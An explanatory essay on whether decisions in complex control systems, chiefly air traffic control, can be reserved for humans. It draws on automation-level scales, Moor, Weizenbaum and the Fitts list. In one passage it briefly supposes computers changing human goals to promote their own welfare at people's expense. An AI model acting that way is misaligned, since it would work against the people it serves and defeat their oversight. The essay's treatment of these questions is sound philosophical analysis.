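# Can decision making be reserved for humans in high-complexity control systems?

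## What does it mean to reserve a decision for humans?

Air traffic control, nuclear reactor protection systems and power grid operation all combine human and automatic decisions. Engineers use the term function allocation for dividing a system's tasks between people and machines. A reserved decision is one that a rule, a design or a principle leaves to humans alone. Many other decisions look much the same from the outside but stay with people only because nobody has yet built a machine to make them.

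People who want to reserve decisions for humans often make blanket claims, which cover a whole class of decisions or systems and set no limit of time, task or conditions. For example, de Vos (2026) reports that two pilots' federations want command, accountability and final decision-making in civil aviation to remain human. Whether a blanket claim can be true depends a good deal on what the decisions are. Air traffic control is a convenient case to study because recorders keep the radar tracks and radio calls, and the profession has a numerical standard for failure.

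### One flight through one sector

Suppose an airliner is flying from Madrid to Warsaw at 37,000 feet and will cross southern Germany. The airspace there is divided into sectors, blocks of sky that are each managed by a small team. Usually one controller talks to the aircraft while a colleague plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Their first duty is to maintain separation, which typically means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

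Flow management, rather than either of those controllers, makes the earliest decision about this flight, hours before take-off. It plans routes and departure times so that no airspace is overloaded. In Europe, staff at Eurocontrol, which coordinates the continent's air traffic, compare the flight plans that airlines have filed with the number of aircraft each sector can take in an hour. If too many are heading for the same sector, flow managers set a limit, and a computer program then determines which flights take off later and by how much, although staff can change the result. American traffic managers also have SMART, a tool that combines roughly 200 data streams to anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026).

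As the airliner approaches the sector, a computer passes its details from the previous unit to the next, which controllers used to do by telephone. Another aircraft has left Munich and is climbing towards 37,000 feet on a crossing path, and the two may pass too close. This predicted loss of separation is called a conflict. Software that compares predicted paths several minutes ahead may mark the pair on the screen, though experienced controllers have often spotted the conflict already. They also have to judge whether it is real, because if a climbing aircraft is slower than the computer assumed, it may pass harmlessly behind.

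Choosing a solution is the controller's job. The controller could stop the climbing aircraft at 36,000 feet, turn the airliner a few degrees to pass behind it, or wait a minute and look again. The best choice depends on a thunderstorm to the north, what the next sector's controller expects, and a third aircraft that may already be using 36,000 feet.

The controller then issues a clearance, an authorisation or instruction to an aircraft, by radio or as a text message over a data link. The crew read it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Sometimes the crew cannot comply, and say so. The controller then checks compliance by watching the aircraft's altitude on the screen. Many aircraft also transmit the level that the crew have set on the autopilot, so the controller can spot a wrong setting before the aircraft climbs or descends. If the two aircraft are still on course to get too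 close, a short-term conflict alert flashes perhaps two minutes before they would lose separation. The alert typically warns of the problem but leaves the controller to decide how to resolve it.

The last layer is TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. When a collision looks imminent, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that they do not send both crews the same way. International rules require the crew to follow the advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. On most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but a computer chooses it, and the controller usually learns of it from a radio call.

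The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), in its *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), describes automation in air traffic control as a supporting tool that offers information and suggestions and "does not make decisions on its own". That is a fair description of automation in the controller's own work of keeping aircraft apart, but it fits less well where one program assigns take-off times and another chooses the manoeuvre to avoid a collision. IFATCA says its description is true "for the moment", because research projects are looking at automatically generated clearances.

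### What makes such a system complex

A control system is highly complex when it has many parts that affect one another, little slack to absorb a mistake, and decisions that must be made quickly. The Madrid flight is a small example of all three. Stopping the Munich departure at 36,000 feet solves one conflict and may create another. A storm that closes a route pushes its traffic into sectors where controllers had planned for light traffic. Everyone on a radio frequency has to take turns speaking.

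Aircraft cannot stop and wait, either. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. At that rate they would cover the 5-mile separation standard in under twenty seconds, and a controller who notices them 40 miles apart has two and a half minutes to understand the problem, choose a response, give the instruction, hear the readback and see the turn begin.

In a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second, and when one line fails, its load moves at once to the lines around it, which may then fail too. In a reactor, some faults require a shutdown before an operator could diagnose them.

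Some important parts of a control system do not appear on any diagram of it. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of a construction worker whose digger cuts the power supply to New York's approach control centre. The study's panel thought that no reliability analyst would have foreseen this, let alone estimated its probability.

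Complexity alone doesn't determine whether a decision should be reserved for humans. Unusual combinations of events seem to be a reason to keep people involved, but having only twenty seconds to respond seems to be a reason not to rely on them. Which reason is stronger probably varies between decisions, so it helps to have a way of breaking decisions into parts.

### The stages of a decision and the ten levels

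The panel at the National Research Council distinguished between acquiring information, selecting an action and implementing it. Acquiring information covers everything from receiving a radar signal to calculating how long two aircraft have until they meet, so it is clearer to split it into gathering and analysing. A decision then has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out.

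In the Munich conflict, radar and transponders gather nearly all the information, and software and the controller share the analysis. Only the controller selects the action. Then either the controller speaks the instruction and the pilot carries it out by hand, or a message conveys it and an autopilot carries it out.

People who reserve a decision for a human usually mean that the human chooses among the options, but this can leave a good deal of influence elsewhere. For example, the panel describes filtering, a kind of information automation in which a display greys out or removes aircraft that seem irrelevant to a problem. A controller who cannot see an aircraft will not think of moving it, so whoever designed the filter has influenced the decision even though the controller makes it.

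Machines can also do more or less of the selecting. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a ten-level scale of how much the machine does in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The National Research Council used the following version for air traffic.

| Level of automation | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; people make every decision and take every action |
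| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human |

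For the Munich departure, a controller at level 1 has a radar picture and a radio and works out everything unaided. At level 4, the screen shows one proposal, "stop climb at 36,000 feet", which the controller can read to the pilot, change or ignore. At level 5, the computer sends that clearance to the cockpit when the controller presses a key. At level 6, the computer sends it after fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels it. At level 7, the computer sends it immediately and displays a note on the controller's screen.

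The panel described the levels as qualitative and relative, so level 6 is not twice as automatic as level 3. The border between levels 4 and 5 is blurry, because the panel allowed for a level 4 suggestion that the controller relays by data link with a single keystroke. Above that border, the controller no longer has the option of acting by hand.

A level also describes a single task rather than a whole system. A controller may resolve conflicts at level 1 while a computer starts the hand-off of each aircraft to the next sector by itself, at roughly level 7. The panel considered automatic hand-offs low-risk because their consequences are easy to predict. Air traffic control as a whole therefore has no single level, and planners who give it one may be using another scale. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the partnership that runs European air traffic research, puts Europe at "automation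 level 0" by 2030. Sheridan and Verplank's scale starts at level 1, where the computer gives no help, but SESAR's level 0 allows machine learning that supports flow management and control.

Public debate more often uses three broader terms. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until the human approves each action (levels 1 to 5). A human is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the human watches and can intervene (levels 6 and 7). A human is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time (above level 7). Level 8 is borderline, since a person who happened to ask at the right moment might still intervene.

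These terms describe who has authority. Controllers also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) uses the phrase to warn about designs that keep controllers at a distance from live traffic and so erode the skills they would need in a novel event. A controller who approves every suggestion without reading it has authority but is out of the loop in this second sense. A rule that requires human approval doesn't ensure that the controller considers each decision.

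### Three claims in the same words

"Humans must decide" can mean that machines cannot make the decision, that they would decide less well than people do, or that they ought not to decide however well they would do it. People easily switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph. This matters because evidence or arguments for one may not support the others.

The boldest claim is that machines cannot decide, and a single working counterexample would refute it. Even many failed prototypes would not prove it, because the next one might work. Its defenders need to show in principle either that the task includes something no machine could ever do or that whatever a machine does is not deciding. The second argument depends on the meaning of "deciding", which the philosopher James Moor analysed in the 1970s.

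A list of automation failures doesn't show that machines would do worse than people unless it is compared with how often people go wrong on the same traffic. Any such comparison also holds only for the machine, task and conditions tested. Machines might do worse in thunderstorms but not on quiet nights, and the result might change from one year to the next, so it is weak support for a general claim.

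The claim that machines should not decide, however well they perform, must rest on a moral, legal or political reason, such as that someone must be held responsible for a death, or that people have a right not to have a machine decide whether they live or die. Performance figures cannot settle the claim, but other facts can still be relevant. For example, if a human must decide so that someone can be held responsible, it matters whether that person had any real chance to refuse.

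Suppose, as an invented example, that controllers and a program each handle the same thousand hours of simulated air traffic. The controllers let aircraft get too close four times, and the program does so eight times. This supports the claim that machines would do the job worse than humans, but it disproves the claim that machines cannot do it, at least in the simulator. A year later, an improved program lets aircraft get too close only twice. Someone who said "humans must decide" on grounds of safety should then change sides.

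Someone who believes on principle that the decision should be reserved for humans can still hold that view, but in this case following it leads to two more losses of separation for every thousand hours. They can reply that the principle justifies the additional losses, and in some settings that may well be right, but they can no longer give safety as the reason.

### Some real specimens

The most prominent recent example is Pope Leo XIV's address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English wording from Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead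 of weapons talks*).

This is mainly a claim about what machines should not do. The Pope worries that a person on a list of suspects or in a border database may be reduced to a piece of data, and that machines with legal rights would obscure human responsibility, neither of which better software would resolve.

The two sentences differ in what they require, though. "Never delegated" sounds like a human in the loop, while "subject to oversight" would seem to allow a human on the loop, who watches while a machine acts. The scope is uncertain too. Leo XIV recalled that his predecessor Francis had told the G7 leaders in 2024 that no one should entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. Decisions that concern human life are a far larger class, which, read literally, includes every clearance in the sector over southern Germany and every resolution advisory. The Pope was talking about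 border controls and autonomous weapons, and it seems unlikely that he meant to condemn collision-avoidance systems, but the sentence makes no exception for them.

*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), from the controllers' federation IFATCA, sets a policy that systems based on artificial intelligence or machine learning should serve only as decision support and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO", the air traffic control officer. The policy makes no exception for easy tasks or quiet hours and sets no review date. Read strictly, it allows level 5 but never level 6.

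IFATCA argues that people must remain part of the system to adapt to situations that designers never anticipated, which is a claim about who performs better. It also raises the separate question of who is liable when a controller follows bad advice or rejects advice that turns out to be good.

The federation's position is less absolute than its headline. Under the same policy, a controller's responsibility should be reduced to match the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. There would be little need for this sliding scale if machines never took over decisions. In IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025), a working group lists "who is in control", the machine or the controller, as something for all the parties to discuss during design, although the policy had already settled that question.

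The organisations that employ controllers use similar language. In *Automate to illuminate*, a magazine article from the providers' trade body CANSO, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who manages human performance at the Austrian provider Austro Control, ends an interview with "Keep humans in charge!" She argues that expertise, improvisation and coordination are human strengths in real emergencies, and that automation should never take accountability away from operators or supervisors. A reader could agree with the slogan for either reason, but only the first would lose its force if machines became good at emergencies.

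A claim about human roles can be much more limited than these. In 1998 the National Research Council panel recommended high levels of automation for selecting actions in tasks with little uncertainty or risk. Where uncertainty and risk are greater, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4), because controllers who hand over more may lose vigilance, awareness of the traffic, manual skill and teamwork. The panel allowed higher levels for designs that prevent those losses and allow recovery from failure.

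The panel's choice to stop at level 4 is open to dispute, and it is worth checking again because machines have improved over nearly three decades. It can be tested by comparing controllers who work at level 4 with controllers who work at level 6. If the level 6 controllers kept their skills and recovered from failures just as well, the panel's reasons for stopping at level 4 would no longer hold.

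## Is decision making an inherently human function?

Some philosophers still hold that machines cannot make decisions, at least moral ones. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson says that AI can mimic human decision making but cannot truly make moral choices. A similar doubt arises about choices that may not look moral, such as stopping a climb at 36,000 feet. Perhaps a computer that selects that level has only imitated a decision. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, approached the question by asking what making a decision consists of.

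### Moor's account of deciding

In what Moor calls the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action by any method, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, comparing them, and selecting one because of the comparison. Few people would deny that computers can decide in the narrow sense, since choosing by coin toss would count. The dispute is about whether they can decide in the broad sense.

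Moor disputes the argument that computers cannot make decisions because they only do arithmetic. He replies that arithmetic is one description of what a computer does, and often not the most useful one. His example is a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel that played checkers (draughts). Samuel estimated that searching the whole game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of terms, each measuring some feature of the board. It played many games, sometimes against itself, and adjusted the weights according to how well it did. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion.

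A person could choose moves with the same formula, though much more slowly, and we would still say that person was making decisions. Likewise, a program that resolved the conflict over southern Germany would be deciding in the broad sense, because it would list the available levels and headings, predict where each would put the two aircraft, score the results and select one. The short-term conflict alert does not decide in this sense, because it does not select anything.

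Moor responds to another objection, that decisions must be conscious, by pointing out that many human decisions are not. People choose food and clothes without knowing what influenced them, and a driver in heavy traffic can make complex decisions while thinking about something else.

This reply seems weaker than the one about arithmetic. The distracted driver is still conscious and can attend to the road if a lorry swerves. Someone could insist that only a conscious being can decide, even if it sometimes does so without noticing.

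But if nothing a computer does counts as deciding, a computer could handle every aircraft in a sector, with no controllers present, without breaking a rule that only humans may decide. People who want such a rule presumably want it to forbid this, so they need a sense of "decide" in which the computer is deciding.

Finally, someone might say that people are the real decision makers because they use computers to make decisions. Moor thinks this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide, which also takes authority and the right position. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them.

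The ability to make a decision is different from the power to make it. An air traffic controller who has just gone off shift can resolve a conflict as well as an hour earlier, but may no longer issue a clearance. Similarly, one program could run at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where it only makes a suggestion, or at level 7, where it acts and then informs the controller. The program would have the same ability at both levels but more power at level 7. Reserving a decision for humans means withholding power from machines, so someone can accept everything Moor says about ability and still favour reserving decisions for humans.

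Moor insisted on the word "decision" because he thought that people who avoid it tend to underestimate how much control they are handing over.

### Are there decisions a machine could never make well?

Even if a machine can decide, it might be bound to decide badly. Logicians have proved that no computer can reliably work out whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever, which is known as the halting problem. Moor replies that people seem to have the same limitation, and that computers would probably do better than people at the cases anyone actually tried. The problem also seems unlikely to matter in air traffic control, where the task is to predict a few minutes of flight.

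Moor thought that how well a computer can do any intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks, nobody in 1979 knew whether computers would ever match people. He therefore disagreed with optimists such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that computers would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future".

It also put him at odds with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who concluded in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely. Dreyfus argued that people grasp a situation as a whole and see what matters in it without working through rules, and that all intelligent behaviour depends on such capacities, which nobody could program. An experienced controller who glances at a screen and sees at once which pair of aircraft needs watching would be an example.

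Moor accepted much of this description but not the conclusion. Even if people do not notice themselves following rules, a computer might still be able to carry out the underlying processes. His counterexample to sweeping pessimism was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even by the standard of the best chemists, but in most of chemistry computers were novices or worse.

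Moor conceded that computers were not good at puns. Programs such as ChatGPT can now handle puns and most other ambiguous language, so Dreyfus's prediction was wrong. His description of expertise has held up better. The programs that succeeded learned from enormous numbers of examples, whereas Dreyfus had mainly attacked attempts to reduce the world to explicit facts and rules.

### Weizenbaum and the wrong basis for a right decision

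Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an argument that could hold however much computers improve. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's remarks into questions. He considered it a gimmick. But his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was appalled, and he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) partly in response.

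When a reviewer accused Weizenbaum of saying that computers must be stupid, he replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) by pointing to a passage in his book where he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that a computer has to learn about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to a certain range of human affairs. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, describes what computers lack as concerns rooted in the human body and in history.

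Weizenbaum applied this to judges and psychiatrists. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct, but said computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore agreed with Moor that computers can decide. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the SSRC Just Tech summary of his book, he distinguished deciding, which is computation, from choosing, which is a product of judgement and can take emotions into account.

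Suppose that a program sentences a burglar to eighteen months in prison, the same sentence an experienced judge would have given. On Weizenbaum's view, this is still wrong. A court arguably owes the burglar a sentence from someone who understands what it means to lose eighteen months of a life, and the same sentence from a machine, which has no life to lose, is not the same treatment. He reasoned similarly about therapy. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, he wrote, but it harms the patient too, and he feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects. Evidence that machines get good results does not refute this argument, because Weizenbaum already grants that they might.

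Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set out the argument in steps. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of human experience that language cannot describe. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathizing with them.

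Weizenbaum held that the limits on computers were a matter of what ought to be done, and that no question beginning with "can" would settle them. But the middle step of this reconstruction is about what computers can do, and if it is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

He was also inconsistent about how long the limits would last. In a passage quoted by Angus, he writes that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet knows how to make them wise. That limit would end if someone found a way, which conflicts with his phrase "always and necessarily". It would be hard to tell when computers had become wise because, as Angus complains, he writes a great deal in the book about the defects of calculation and very little about what judgement is.

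### Does Moor's reply work?

Moor accuses Weizenbaum of confusing lack of information with lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know little about a remote community and still treat its sick better than anyone born there. Likewise, a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor cites MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

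This reply works well where the outsider only lacks information, because somebody can supply it. The doctor can ask which treatments the patients would refuse. The reply is less convincing against the claim that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, which Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who disliked much of the book, considered its persuasive core. Moor's foreign doctor has had that experience, presumably including being ill and frightened, so the example doesn't test whether a decision maker can do without it. MYCIN is a fairer test, but a patient with an infection mostly wants the right drug, and choosing it takes little compassion.

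The reply also doesn't address the burglar's case, since nobody has complained that the sentencing program is incompetent. Moor answers that case by pointing out that Weizenbaum never makes clear whether "bases" means the program's internal workings or the reasons it can give. If he means reasons, a computer might conceivably give outstanding ones, from detailed legal precedents to a superb theory of justice.

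A program could give an excellent reason that played no part in its choice, as people sometimes do. MYCIN was less open to this problem because its explanations came from the rules it used to reach its conclusions. Weizenbaum (1972) had already praised programs of this kind in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. His example was the mathematics program Mathlab. Bugs aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory. He contrasted it with many government and military programs, which were patchworks of techniques that rested on no theory anyone could explain. That same year, in a sentence quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he warned that there would ultimately be "no basis on which one can challenge" the machine's output.

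This complaint is more practical than the one about alien intelligence. A program whose workings people could follow would resolve it, whether or not the machine had a childhood.

Buchanan points out that treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. Keeping aircraft apart in air traffic control seems similar. The crew of the Munich departure do not need the controller to understand their lives, and most passengers would probably prefer that nobody's personal importance affected who had to wait. An instruction to stop at 36,000 feet depends mainly on geometry. People can reasonably ask that it be right and that someone be able to check it.

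Weizenbaum's argument is stronger when two aircraft in distress need the same runway, one short of fuel and the other carrying a passenger who is having a heart attack. Somebody has to weigh a risk to many people against a more certain harm to one, and the people affected might well want the decision made by someone who knows what is at stake for them. But such decisions are a small part of a controller's work, so the argument supports reserving a few unusual decisions for humans much better than it supports reserving all of them.

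### Three maxims that Moor rejects

Moor agreed that ability alone does not settle who should decide. He considered three general rules for restricting computers, called them "dubious maxims", and rejected each with a case where breaking it would do more good than following it.

One proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. Moor sees its appeal, since a computer that told people which shoe to put on first each day might choose perfectly well but would still make their lives worse. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people, saving lives would outweigh anyone's wish to keep making them.

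Wanting to make a decision is a much better reason for keeping it when the consequences fall on oneself, as with choosing which shoe to put on first. Suppose that approach controllers enjoy working out the order in which aircraft land, but a program finds orders that save each flight three minutes of circling. The controllers' enjoyment counts for something, partly because the airport has to recruit them, but the landing order matters mostly to the people in the aircraft.

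Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor replies that some work, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people do it.

That exchange is harder to defend when the worse decisions endanger passengers and the benefit goes to controllers. It is easier to defend for handing aircraft over to the next sector. A controller might time each hand-off more skilfully than a computer, for example by keeping an aircraft that will soon need to turn. But each hand-off takes the controller's attention away from possible conflicts. If a computer does them all, even slightly worse, the controller may do the more dangerous part of the job better, and the sector may be safer. The maxim goes wrong here because it compares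 the human and the machine on one decision at a time.

The last maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor imagines that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override them. There would then be a strong moral argument for making it impossible to override them. (Anyone who tried to apply this would have to be careful with the figures, since people may override a computer mostly in situations that are already dangerous.)

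An air traffic version might be a program that merges four streams of arriving aircraft into one, ninety seconds apart. A controller who holds one aircraft back disturbs the spacing of every aircraft behind it. If trials showed that such interventions caused more losses of separation than they prevented, there would be a case for prohibiting them while the program was running.

Other philosophers are more cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes John Ladd's view that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous. It also describes Arthur Kuflik's distinction between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic reviews. An airport could apply this distinction by forbidding controllers to change individual landing slots while letting managers withdraw the scheduling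 program after a weekly review. However, a weekly review would come too late for an aircraft that the program was mishandling, which is the kind of case that worried Ladd.

Instead of the maxims, Moor proposes asking in each situation whether a computer or a human decision maker would better serve human values and goals. His counterexamples refute the maxims as rules without exceptions. They are less effective against a rule that people adopt because they don't trust themselves to judge each case well. An airline or air traffic provider that could save money on staff may not examine a program's competence very hard, and Moor himself warned that economic incentives could discourage people from asking the right questions. A flat rule such as IFATCA's, that AI shall not replace the controller's decision, will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it is harder to get around when there is money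 to be saved.

### The one exception

Moor thought the only decisions computers should never make are what our basic goals and values are and which of them take priority. He meant values such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further by which to judge the values themselves. He argued that since we want computers to work for our ends, we should not let them change those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

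Moor thought that reserving decisions about basic values for people would hardly restrict computers, because people rarely change those values. This suggests a simple division of labour in which people choose the ends and machines may choose the means.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology at the University of Virginia, thinks this division is impossible. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that values are by their nature intertwined with computer decision making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that means and ends can be distinguished when analyzing technology in general, but that the distinction blurs in practice.

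Suppose an airliner is approaching an airport at night, and a program has to choose one of three routes for it. The program must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, but can trade any separation beyond that against other things.

| Route | Delay | Extra fuel | People under the path | Nearest other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in over the town | None | None | 3,000 | 7 miles |
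| South of the town now | 3 minutes | 150 kg | 500 | 6 miles |
| Wait, then south of the town | 6 minutes | 300 kg | 500 | 10 miles |

The program gives each route one penalty point per minute of delay, one per 50 kg of fuel, one per 500 people who will hear the aircraft, and two for each mile short of a 10-mile separation from the nearest aircraft. It picks the route with the fewest points. Flying over the town scores 12, waiting scores 13 and going south now scores 15, so the airliner flies over the town.

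If noise counts double, the scores become 18, 14 and 16, and the airliner waits. If noise counts double and the extra distance counts half, they become 15, 14 and 12, and it goes south immediately. Each route wins under some set of weights, even though the aircraft and the town are the same.

So far, this supports Moor. People can set the weights, which express their priorities, and leave the calculation to the program. But hardly anyone has the weights ready beforehand. A government might say that safety comes first, then sleep, then punctuality. If the program applied this ranking literally, it would always choose the 10-mile route, and it would choose an even longer wait if that gave 11 miles. Somebody has to turn the ranking into "two points per mile". People can probably find out whether two is the right number only by judging whether the resulting routes seem acceptable. In that case,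 they are partly working out their priorities by choosing routes, so setting priorities cannot be entirely separate from choosing routes.

Choosing what to measure also involves values. As Weizenbaum put it, "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." Suppose that the 500 people south of the town all live in one village. For each flight, the program counts the people who will hear it, but it keeps no record of who heard the last one, so every flight it routes south wakes the same village. After a year the villagers might reasonably say that this is unfair. The designers never gave fairness a weight, though nobody had decided that it didn't matter, and the problem became visible only after hundreds of route choices.

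Even the forecasts involve value judgments. The 7 miles for the direct route is an estimate, and the true distance might be 5.5 miles if there is an unexpected wind. Whether the program should use the most likely distance or the worst plausible one depends on how cautious people want it to be, but the choice may look like a technical detail and be left to an engineer.

The problem is even harder if the program learns its own weights, as Samuel's checkers program did. Learning them was harmless in checkers because the goal of winning was fixed and the weights only estimated which positions lead to a win. Here the weights determine how much sleep is worth a minute of delay, so a program that adjusted them would be setting priorities among human values, which Moor wanted to forbid. If its designers gave it a fixed target instead, such as fewer complaints from residents, their choice of target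 would set those priorities, and the program might learn to send aircraft over people who don't complain.

Johnson therefore seems right that no clear line separates choosing values from choosing routes. Moor's exception is also larger than he believed, because it covers priorities among values as well as the values themselves. People rarely change their minds about whether life and happiness matter, but someone has to set priorities whenever safety, sleep and time conflict. On a strict reading, the exception would stop a computer from choosing any route that involved such a conflict unless people had already settled the trade-off, while a looser reading that covers only the most general aims would let computers make most of the trade-offs that people argue about.

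A more modest version could still work, in which people reserve the power to approve the weights, set limits that the program may not break (such as the 5 miles), and change both when the results look wrong. The program's choices would still reflect values that nobody had fully spelled out, but people would have the final say over them. For that to have much effect, someone would have to check the routes regularly, and the villagers would need a way to complain.

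Human controllers also balance noise, delay and spacing, usually without stating any weights, and a government that sets noise policy leaves much of the balancing to them. If entangled values disqualified a decision maker, they would disqualify anyone the government delegated the job to. Controllers balance these goals somewhat differently from one another, while a program applies the same weights to every flight. A bad weight can therefore do more harm than one controller's bad habit, but it is also easier to find and correct.

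## Can lists of human strengths settle who should decide?

Moor thought that only evidence could show how well a computer does a given task. Many engineers and psychologists have looked for a shortcut by comparing the general abilities of people and machines. If people are better at judgement and machines are better at routine, it seems to follow that people should make the decisions that require judgement. The best-known comparison of this kind was written in 1951 for air traffic control.

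### The Fitts list

In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning America's future air traffic system, paid for a study of the part people should play in it. Ten psychologists visited control centres and interviewed staff. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), listed eleven abilities. Engineers call this the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

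| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
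| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

The psychologists gave examples for most of these. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. People recognise their own car from any angle and under any amount of dust. They thought judgement was largely a matter of memory, because an experienced controller in a new emergency can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about.

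They limited the list to comparing people with "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do later. They also warned that the choice between people and machines depended on cost, training and the upkeep of skills.

They also did not conclude that people should have the last word on safety. They thought people were poor monitors, who become bored and sometimes fall asleep, so they wanted machines to monitor people instead. They recommended equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to break basic safety rules, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A controller could not override it. They wrote the most famous list of human strengths, but they also proposed the kind of machine that Moor defended 28 years later.

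### What has happened to the human column

Machines have clearly overtaken people on some of the list's entries. Electronic detectors can register single photons, and databases store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, engineers at Delft University of Technology, reviewed the list's history in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), sixty years after the list appeared. They reported that computers could already beat people at face recognition, lip-reading and general-knowledge questions under certain circumstances. Computer pattern recognition has improved a great deal since.

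In 1951, no machine could reason inductively, that is, draw general principles from many observations. Machine learning is a kind of induction. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about forty years of weather records, forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the leading European system on most measures. Fitts and his colleagues gave Einstein's original idea for his theory as their example of induction, and people still disagree about how close programs have come to that kind of originality.

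Judgement is harder to assess because the word covers several things. One is predicting an outcome from the facts of a case. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues compared clinicians with statistical formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although the clinicians did better in a minority of studies. But such formulas need many past cases with known outcomes. The controller in the 1951 example has an emergency with no close precedent, and there is no large collection of such emergencies on which to train or test a program.

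In the entry on improvisation, the psychologists wrote that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designer built into it. They illustrated how many solutions a person can find to one problem by asking readers to think of all the ways the paragraph they were reading could have been written. A language model can now produce a hundred versions of a paragraph in a few minutes, and can attempt tasks that nobody programmed it to do.

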